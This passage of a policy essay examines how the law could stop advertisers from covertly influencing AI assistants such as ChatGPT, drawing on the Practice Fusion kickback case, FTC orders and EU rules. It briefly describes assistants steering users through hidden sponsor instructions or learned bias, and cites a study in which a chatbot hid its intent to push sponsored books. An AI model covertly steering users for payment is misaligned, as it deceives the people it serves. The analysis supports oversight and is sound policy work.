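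Repeat offences are also common elsewhere in the industry. When Pfizer settled in 2009, it was already under a 2004 integrity agreement that followed illegal promotion of the epilepsy drug Neurontin. Arnold, Stewart and Beck (2020), in *Financial Penalties Imposed on Large Pharmaceutical Firms for Illegal Activities*, found that 22 of 26 large drug companies had paid penalties between 2003 and 2016, for a total of $33 billion. A large fine and an outside reviewer often fail to end the practice, although the companies might have behaved worse without integrity agreements.

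The government can impose a harsher penalty by excluding a company from federal health programmes. It has rarely done this to a large manufacturer because patients would lose access to its drugs. In Pfizer's case, a subsidiary with no business of its own pleaded guilty, as CNN reported in 2010, and was excluded instead of the parent company. A ban on ChatGPT would be equally hard to carry out because so many people depend on it. Suspending OpenAI's advertising business for a year would be a more credible threat, because users would keep the assistant.

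Practice Fusion's agreement addressed the offence more directly than a general review of the company's conduct would have. An outside organisation had to approve every sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The company also had to report any evidence of kickbacks at its competitors and publish documents about the scheme, more than 400 of which went online, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. A regulator could impose similar conditions on an AI company after a breach.

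### Hospitals that restricted sales visits

Some teaching hospitals did not wait for prosecutors and restricted drug companies' contact with their doctors. Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, studied 19 of them in five states. Their rules covered things like gifts, meals and where sales representatives could go. The study compared 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors who were not subject to such rules, using about 16 million prescriptions from 2006 to 2012. For each group, Larkin and colleagues measured the change in prescribing after a hospital introduced its rules, then subtracted the comparison group's change from the hospital's:

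$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{hospital}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

The subtraction removes trends that affected both groups, such as the arrival of a cheap generic drug. Before the rules, a drug that sales representatives promoted had an average market share of 19.3% among the hospitals' doctors. The rules were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, or about 9% of that share. Drugs without such promotion gained 0.84 points.

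Enforcement seems to have mattered. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that restricted gifts, restricted access and set out how they would enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight hospitals that did not do all three. The hospitals chose their own policies, so those with strict rules may also have discouraged expensive drugs in other ways.

The effect was modest, but it applied to ordinary sales visits that were mostly legal and no prosecutor would have investigated. An AI company could similarly bar advertisers and its own sales staff from any meeting about training, hidden instructions or sources. At Practice Fusion, such a rule would have kept Purdue's marketing director out of the design calls.

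### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will avoid an offence if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If G is the gain, F the penalty and p the chance of being caught, the penalty deters when

$$pF > G, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{G}{F}$$

Practice Fusion received about $1 million from Purdue and paid $145 million, so the penalty deters if the chance of being caught is above 1/145, or about 0.7%. The required chance rises with other reasonable choices of gain and penalty:

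| Gain | Penalty | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue's payment, $1 million | Whole settlement, $145 million | 0.7% |
| Purdue's payment, $1 million | Criminal fine and forfeiture for this deal, $26.4 million | 3.8% |
| Extra sales in Purdue's forecasts, $1.3–2 million | Whole settlement | 0.9–1.4% |
| Extra sales in Practice Fusion's forecast, $8.5–11.3 million | Whole settlement | 5.8–7.8% |
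| Fourteen deals at $1 million each | Whole settlement | 9.7% |

The 0.7% figure makes the penalty look stronger than it was, because the $145 million covered more than one deal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, that sum also resolved claims about 13 other paid alerts and about the false certification. The agreement does not state what the other alerts earned, so the last row uses an assumed $1 million for each.

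The rows with extra sales combine the two companies, although Purdue got the sales and Practice Fusion paid the $145 million. They also use sales rather than profits, which overstates the gain. Purdue faced its own penalties, including a criminal fine of $3.544 billion and a forfeiture of $2 billion, but these penalties were for much more than the alert. Purdue was also bankrupt, and the plea agreement required it to pay only $225 million of the forfeiture.

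All the thresholds are below 10%, yet Practice Fusion made 14 such deals, perhaps partly because nobody could have predicted the penalty. Practice Fusion's was the first criminal case against a maker of medical-record software, so a manager in 2015 might have expected a small fine or none. To deter a company, a regulator has to announce the scale of the penalty in advance and apply it consistently.

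The sum also holds only if whoever decides to take the money pays the penalty. Practice Fusion was once reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion. Allscripts, a larger software company, offered $225 million to $250 million for it in 2017, withdrew the offer after eClinicalWorks settled, and then bought it for $100 million. Fierce Healthcare's *Allscripts' Practice Fusion receives grand jury subpoena related to EHR certification* reports that Practice Fusion turned down bids of up to $145 million because Allscripts promised to absorb the cost of the investigation. Allscripts therefore guaranteed most of a penalty for conduct that began before it owned the company.

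Practice Fusion's shareholders probably lost money through the lower sale price. They got nothing from the sale, while planned payouts to managers ranged from $750,000 to $7 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Allscripts offered to buy Practice Fusion for $250M*. These figures do not show that the people who received the money had any part in the scheme, but they do show that executives can collect millions while their company is heading for a $145 million penalty. The employee who closed the Purdue deal earned a commission on it. The settlement left individuals open to later charges, but the Vermont prosecutor would not tell reporters whether any would follow, Medical Xpress (2020) reported.

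Owners do sometimes pay. The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, is funding most of a $7.4 billion settlement over the opioid crisis. Colliander (2026), in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*, reports that in October 2026 a judge refused to halt the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, whose proceeds will go towards the settlement. The ruling came 19 years after the first guilty plea, and the settlement concerns one of the worst public health disasters in American history. Owners are unlikely to have to pay in this way over a hidden commission on hotel bookings.

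A law could penalize managers sooner by making them return bonuses. GlaxoSmithKline's 2012 integrity agreement let the company recover several years of bonuses from executives if they, or people they supervised, committed serious misconduct. It also required the company to stop paying sales staff according to sales in their own territories. An AI company could hold back part of its executives' pay for five years, roughly the time it took to punish Practice Fusion.

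The gains from influencing an assistant could be much larger than Purdue's. Suppose OpenAI earned $2 billion a year from ads and could raise that by 10%, or $200 million, by letting advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. If the chance of being caught in any year were 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion for each year of the offence to deter this. Doubling the chance of detection would halve that figure, so spending on audits and whistleblowers can substitute for larger fines.

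### What a ban for assistants would have to define

A ban could copy the structure of the Anti-Kickback Statute without the condition about federal money. It should define payment as "anything of value" rather than "advertising fees", because a seller could offer free computing, data or a discount instead of a fee. Like the statute, it should cover both the seller that pays and the company that accepts, so that either has a reason to report the other.

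The definition of a recommendation would need to be at least as broad. Purdue paid for a menu entry and a reminder to ask about pain rather than for praise of OxyContin. For an assistant, the ban should apply to every part of the system that a register of payments would cover, including training, and should also forbid payments for omitting something.

Labelled ads beside the answer could remain legal, provided the company kept them separate from it. Commissions are harder to regulate. If every hotel pays the same 10%, the company has no financial reason to favour one hotel over another at the same price, but it still earns more from expensive rooms. A fixed fee per booking removes that incentive, though the company still earns only when the user books something. Lawmakers could allow fixed fees that are equal for all sellers, as long as the company discloses them and doesn't use the income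 as a training signal or a launch metric.

Whether to require intent is another difficult choice. The statute punishes only people who act knowingly and willfully, which is appropriate when the penalty may be prison. But an AI company could come to favour its partners by optimising for product metrics, without anyone planning it. A reasonable law would fine the company for the payment and its effect regardless of intent, and reserve criminal charges for managers who knew. It should also exempt obvious cases of self-interest, such as a shop's own assistant recommending the shop's goods.

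Even a well-drafted ban on payments would leave investor pressure to other controls.

### What free services would lose

The main drawback of a ban is the loss of income that helps pay for free use. Practice Fusion's software was free to doctors partly because drug companies paid for alerts. In 2018, under its new owner, the company began charging doctors a subscription. The company's sale had other causes, but the change shows how users can end up paying when sponsors don't.

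Since the end of 2012, Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommend to ordinary customers. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the Treasury and the financial regulator published in 2016, found that the reforms had improved the quality of advice but that people with small sums to invest often could not afford it. A similar ban for AI assistants would probably price out fewer people, because serving one more person costs far less with an assistant than with a human adviser, but poorer users would still be affected most.

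The ban should cost OpenAI's current business almost nothing if the company is keeping its promise of answer independence. It would reduce future income, such as commissions on purchases that assistants make for their users. If an assistant had 500 million free users and would have earned $2 billion a year from such commissions without the ban, the loss would be $4 per user a year. The company could recover that through labelled ads, a cheap subscription or tighter limits on free use. Replacing $40 per user a year would be harder, which is a reason to pass a ban before companies rely on the money.

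## Enforcing the law against assistants that carry advertising

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on paid recommendations, so regulators have to rely on laws about search engines, manipulation and deceptive advertising. Those laws forbid some of what an assistant's owner might do for money. But regulators have been slow to enforce such laws against large technology companies, and some fines have been small compared with the companies' revenue.

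### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. Until then the category had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how the companies count users.

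OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, pay for a yearly audit, publish an archive of its ads and give vetted researchers access to data. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that it must set up a compliance function independent of its other operations. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. On annualised revenue of $50 billion, that would be $3 billion, the amount ChatGPT's ads would earn in a year at their fastest reported pace.

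The risk assessment is the duty most likely to affect the independence of answers. The law, as published by the Council of the EU, requires a company to consider consumer protection among other rights, and to examine how its systems for selecting and presenting ads influence each risk. The company must also do an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Commissions on bookings might be such a feature. But the law contains no rule that payment must never influence an answer, so the Commission would have to argue that hidden steering is a systemic risk to consumers and that OpenAI had done too little about it. That argument is untested.

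The public may have to wait until spring 2028 to read the first audit of ChatGPT, about 20 months after ads reached its European users. Under the audit rules summarised in EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act*, a company has a year from the start of its duties to complete the audit, and three more months to publish the report. Under the full rule, also on EUR-Lex, the audited period starts only when the duties begin, so the audit will not cover the first four months of European ads.

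Treating ChatGPT as a search engine also leaves a gap in ad labelling. The DSA requires online platforms to mark each ad, name the advertiser and explain why the user is seeing it, and bans them from using designs that deceive or manipulate people. PPC Land points out that the law does not class search engines as online platforms, so they must provide a public ad archive but not the explanation beside each ad. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) warns in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that even the archive may omit advertisers' "context hints", which describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear.

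*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is partly a platform because users can build custom versions of it. If the Commission accepted this, the rules on labels and manipulative design could apply to at least part of the service. So far, the Commission has designated ChatGPT only as a search engine.

### When ChatGPT answers without searching

It is unclear whether the new duties cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. ChatGPT determines automatically when to search. When users ask about mattresses, it might look up current prices for one and recommend a brand to another from what it learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of queries that trigger a search, so if the duties cover only answers that use search, about half of ChatGPT's answers would be left out.

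The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says that it can now investigate the functions behind the designated services and, where applicable, "any related system". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function could count as a related system. That seems reasonable, since search answers and chat answers come from the same product. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that a model trained on much of the internet does a search engine's job even when it is offline. This is harder to accept, because an offline model doesn't search any websites, and the DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all of them.

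Earlier designations give some support to the narrow reading. The Commission designated WhatsApp for its public Channels and Snapchat for its social network, not for their private messages. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* also describes legal uncertainty about a service of this kind.

The answer matters less for some forms of influence than for others. If OpenAI trained a model on ad clicks, the bias could appear in answers with and without a search, and the Commission could investigate the training even on the narrow reading. If a sponsor's name appeared only in the hidden instructions for chats without a search, the practice might fall outside the DSA.

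Other assistants could follow ChatGPT. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises any service with search or recommendation features and a substantial EU audience to prepare for designation.

### Manipulation and hidden advertising

The EU's AI Act bans manipulation by assistants of any size. The ban covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

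The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, so it could cover an assistant that learned to steer users because steering improved a product metric. The requirement of significant harm is much harder to meet. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot hid its intent and talked people into choosing sponsored books, but a slightly worse book is not a significant harm. An assistant that sends someone in financial trouble to a payday lender comes much closer. The law also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that small losses to millions of people add up to significant harm, although nobody knows whether a court would agree.

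The Commission's guidelines cover harmful AI-driven ads, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, but do not treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself. The guidelines are not binding.

The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, enforces these rules against the main assistants. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office alone now supervises AI systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model. These would include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* says this power began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal information requests to model providers three weeks later.

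EU consumer law fits hidden payments better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans some practices outright, and since 2022 these have included showing search results without clearly disclosing ads or payments for a higher ranking. A regulator doesn't have to prove harm or manipulation. If a hotel chain paid to come first when users asked an assistant for a place to stay, and the assistant didn't say so, the AI company would probably be breaking this rule. But the company could legally continue the practice by labelling it, and the rule would be hard to apply to a preference the model learned in training. National authorities enforce the directive, so the Commission cannot simply add a consumer-law charge to a DSA case.

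### What a false promise costs in the United States

If OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers is false, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive commercial practices. Under the FTC's policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Proof that ads influenced ChatGPT's answers would therefore establish most of what the FTC has to show.

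A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC could therefore ask OpenAI for its evidence without first finding a biased answer. If OpenAI had never compared answers with and without advertising, the lack of a test could become part of the case. This gives companies a legal reason to run counterfactual tests and keep the results.

A company that made no promises could still break the law by disguising an ad as neutral advice. In May 2023 FTC staff wrote in a blog post about generative AI that people should know if a response steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship. Staff posts don't bind companies or the agency, but the underlying rule against disguised ads long predates chatbots.

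The main weakness of FTC enforcement is the penalty. A first deception case usually ends in an order to stop, and the FTC can seek fines of roughly $53,000 per violation if the company later breaks that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main route for recovering customers' money. In one of the FTC's cases over claims about AI, DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making claims it could not support. That case shows only that the law applies to small AI companies, and a payment of that size would be negligible for OpenAI.

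In a September 2025 inquiry, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, so it may reveal something about investor pressure but little about whether advertisers influence shopping advice.

### State laws and bills in Congress

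State attorneys general can enforce their states' deception laws, some of which allow fines for a first offence. California's maximum is $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the fine could reach $250 million, although the judge could set a much lower figure. States have also obtained large settlements from technology companies, such as the $1.4 billion Meta agreed to pay Texas in 2024 over its use of facial recognition.

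Utah directly regulates ads in conversation, but only for mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, such a chatbot may not promote a product unless it clearly identifies the ad and discloses any business relationship behind it. The company also may not use what a person types to choose or tailor ads for other products. A similar rule for general assistants would forbid OpenAI's current practice of matching ads to ChatGPT conversations.

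Proposals in Congress have mostly approached the problem indirectly. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, would have barred online services from using people's data to benefit themselves at users' expense, a rule similar to Lange's fiduciary duty. Repeated attempts to pass it failed. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue over harm from defectively designed AI systems, but someone who overpaid for a hotel room would have trouble suing under it because the loss is small and the defect hard to prove.

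| Law | What it could punish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Failure to assess or reduce risks to consumers | Does not directly forbid paid influence |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Small losses probably do not count |
| EU consumer law | Undisclosed payment for a higher ranking | Allows paid ranking with a label |
| US federal deception law | A false promise, or an ad disguised as advice | Usually no fine for a first offence |
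| Utah's chatbot law | Unmarked ads and the use of conversations to target them | Covers only mental health chatbots |

### Two orders against Facebook

Facebook's history with the FTC shows how long it can take for a false promise to cost a company money. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of repeatedly telling people they could keep information private while letting others see it. Facebook settled. The settlement order, which became final in August 2012, banned further deception about privacy for 20 years and required the outside assessments that PwC later carried out, but it imposed no fine.

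The FTC opened another investigation in March 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. It concluded that Facebook had violated the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends when users believed they had restricted access. It also accused Facebook of targeting ads with phone numbers that people had supplied for account security. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, far more than any company had paid in an American privacy case.

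The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. Investors had expected a fine of around that size, and the shares rose on the day newspapers reported the deal. The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The majority argued that they could not have won as much in court. The dissenters objected that it protected executives from liability and left largely intact the advertising business that had encouraged the violations.

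The new order also required Mark Zuckerberg to certify Facebook's compliance personally every quarter and a committee of independent directors to oversee its privacy programme. These requirements were more demanding than those of the 2012 order, and they seem to have produced more critical information. In 2023 the FTC said the independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme. The agency accused the company, by then called Meta, of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app, and proposed barring it from profiting from data about users under 18. Meta fought the proposal in court.

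Meta says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, so the order probably did change some of its behaviour. But its advertising business kept growing, and the company's revenue rose from $56 billion in 2018 to about $165 billion in 2024. An order could likewise force OpenAI to improve its internal controls without removing its financial reason to get around them.

### Two years to fine X

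The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials*, this was the first fine under the DSA. X had used its blue check marks deceptively, run a deficient ad archive and obstructed researchers. Anyone could have checked the archive from outside. Investigating whether a company had trained its assistant with a reward that included ad revenue would require internal evidence and could easily take longer than the X case.

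| Company | Investigation opened | Penalty | Time taken | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | March 2018 | July 2019 | 16 months | $5 billion |
| X | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months | €120 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 months | €200 million |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | €550 million |

The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case, and delays can begin before an investigation opens. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported that OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million EU search users on 22 October 2025. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026) reported that the Commission said in February it aimed to finish the designation procedure by the end of March. The procedure took until the end of August. By the time the duties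 apply, more than 14 months will have passed since OpenAI reported being far above the threshold.

Delay also weakens a fine as a deterrent, because the company keeps earning money from the practice in the meantime. If the practice earns g a year for T years before the decision, the earlier condition for deterrence, pF > G, becomes

$$pF > gT$$

In the earlier example, influenced answers earn OpenAI $200 million a year. The maximum DSA fine, about $3 billion, would deter this only if the chance of punishment exceeded 13% when the decision came after two years, or 33% when it came after five. A fine the size of X's, about $140 million, would not deter it even if punishment were certain, because OpenAI would earn $400 million in two years. The Commission's later fines have been larger, which suggests that it may be starting with modest penalties and raising them.

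### Pressure from politicians

The US government has openly opposed the EU's enforcement. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) reports that American politicians and technology executives began calling EU digital rules protectionist as soon as Donald Trump returned to office, and treats the tension as both a barrier to enforcement and a reason for it. Less than three weeks after the X fine, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country.

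The pressure did not stop the Commission from fining two Chinese-owned shopping services or designating ChatGPT in 2026. It is harder to tell whether it slowed any decision, because a regulator can always blame a delay on a complicated case. The Centre for Future Generations also asks whether the EU's programme to simplify its rules is better enforcement or capitulation. The changes to the AI Act are not clearly either, since they also gave the AI Office stronger powers over assistants.

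The FTC faces political pressure. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners. That December the agency withdrew an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could generate fake product reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC had reasonable legal doubts about punishing a company for a tool that people could also use honestly. But it withdrew the order in response to the administration's plan for AI, so a company under a similar order could hope that a change of government would end it.

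### Who pays the regulator

A well-known argument about regulatory capture concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992, drug makers have helped pay for the review of their products through fees, which now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's budget for human drugs. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines for its decisions. Congress renews the system every five years, after the agency negotiates its goals with the industry. Critics say this leads the FDA to see drug makers as customers and to value speed over caution.

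Some evidence supports them. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Even if they were right, the finding is evidence of hurried decisions, and not necessarily of favours for the companies that paid.

Defenders of the fees reply that companies pay whether or not the FDA approves a drug, and that the deadlines require only a decision. The money also paid for more reviewers at a time when patients were waiting years for new treatments. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to unsafe drugs. On this evidence, the fees probably did more good than harm. Letting the industry negotiate the agency's goals creates a greater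 risk of capture than the fees do.

The DSA's supervisory fee avoids that problem because paying it does not let companies negotiate the Commission's priorities. But PPC Land reports that the fee cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss, as OpenAI expected to do in 2026, would owe nothing. Companies can also challenge the fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act.

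### The case for waiting

Opponents of early regulation can point out that nobody has shown a company taking money to change a major assistant's answers. Advertising in ChatGPT is less than a year old, and its design could change a lot in two years. A rule written now might regulate sponsored cards below the answer just as companies move to assistants that shop for users. It might also make a weak practice look respectable if companies could claim that a small label satisfied the law.

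The DSA's rule on offering recommendations without profiling is hard to apply to assistants. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that switching off ChatGPT's memory might satisfy the rule, but a person can reveal their job, health and politics within a single conversation, and ChatGPT uses all of it to answer. It is unclear what "without profiling" would mean when users' own questions contain this information.

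Rules can also strengthen the largest companies. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small suppliers than to drop Google or Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers. A start-up that wants to compete with ChatGPT could struggle to pay for audits that OpenAI could easily afford. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users avoids much of this problem, since a service that large can usually afford a compliance team.

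The objection about changing designs is stronger, but it applies mainly to detailed rules. Lawmakers wrote the DSA's definition of a search engine before ChatGPT existed, and its wording about results "in any format" was broad enough to include an assistant. A rule against undisclosed payment for recommendations could be equally general, covering them whether they appeared in a list, a paragraph or a completed booking. Waiting for proof of harm also adds a further delay. Judging by the record, if a regulator opened a case only after a scandal, users would wait another year or two for a decision.

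Lawmakers who are unsure could begin by requiring AI companies to preserve their payment contracts, hidden instructions, training rewards and launch memos, along with a copy of each released model. This would not restrict any product or favour any design. The DSA already makes companies keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years, but a case that began two years after a model's release and took as long as AliExpress's would outlast that period, so ten years would be safer.
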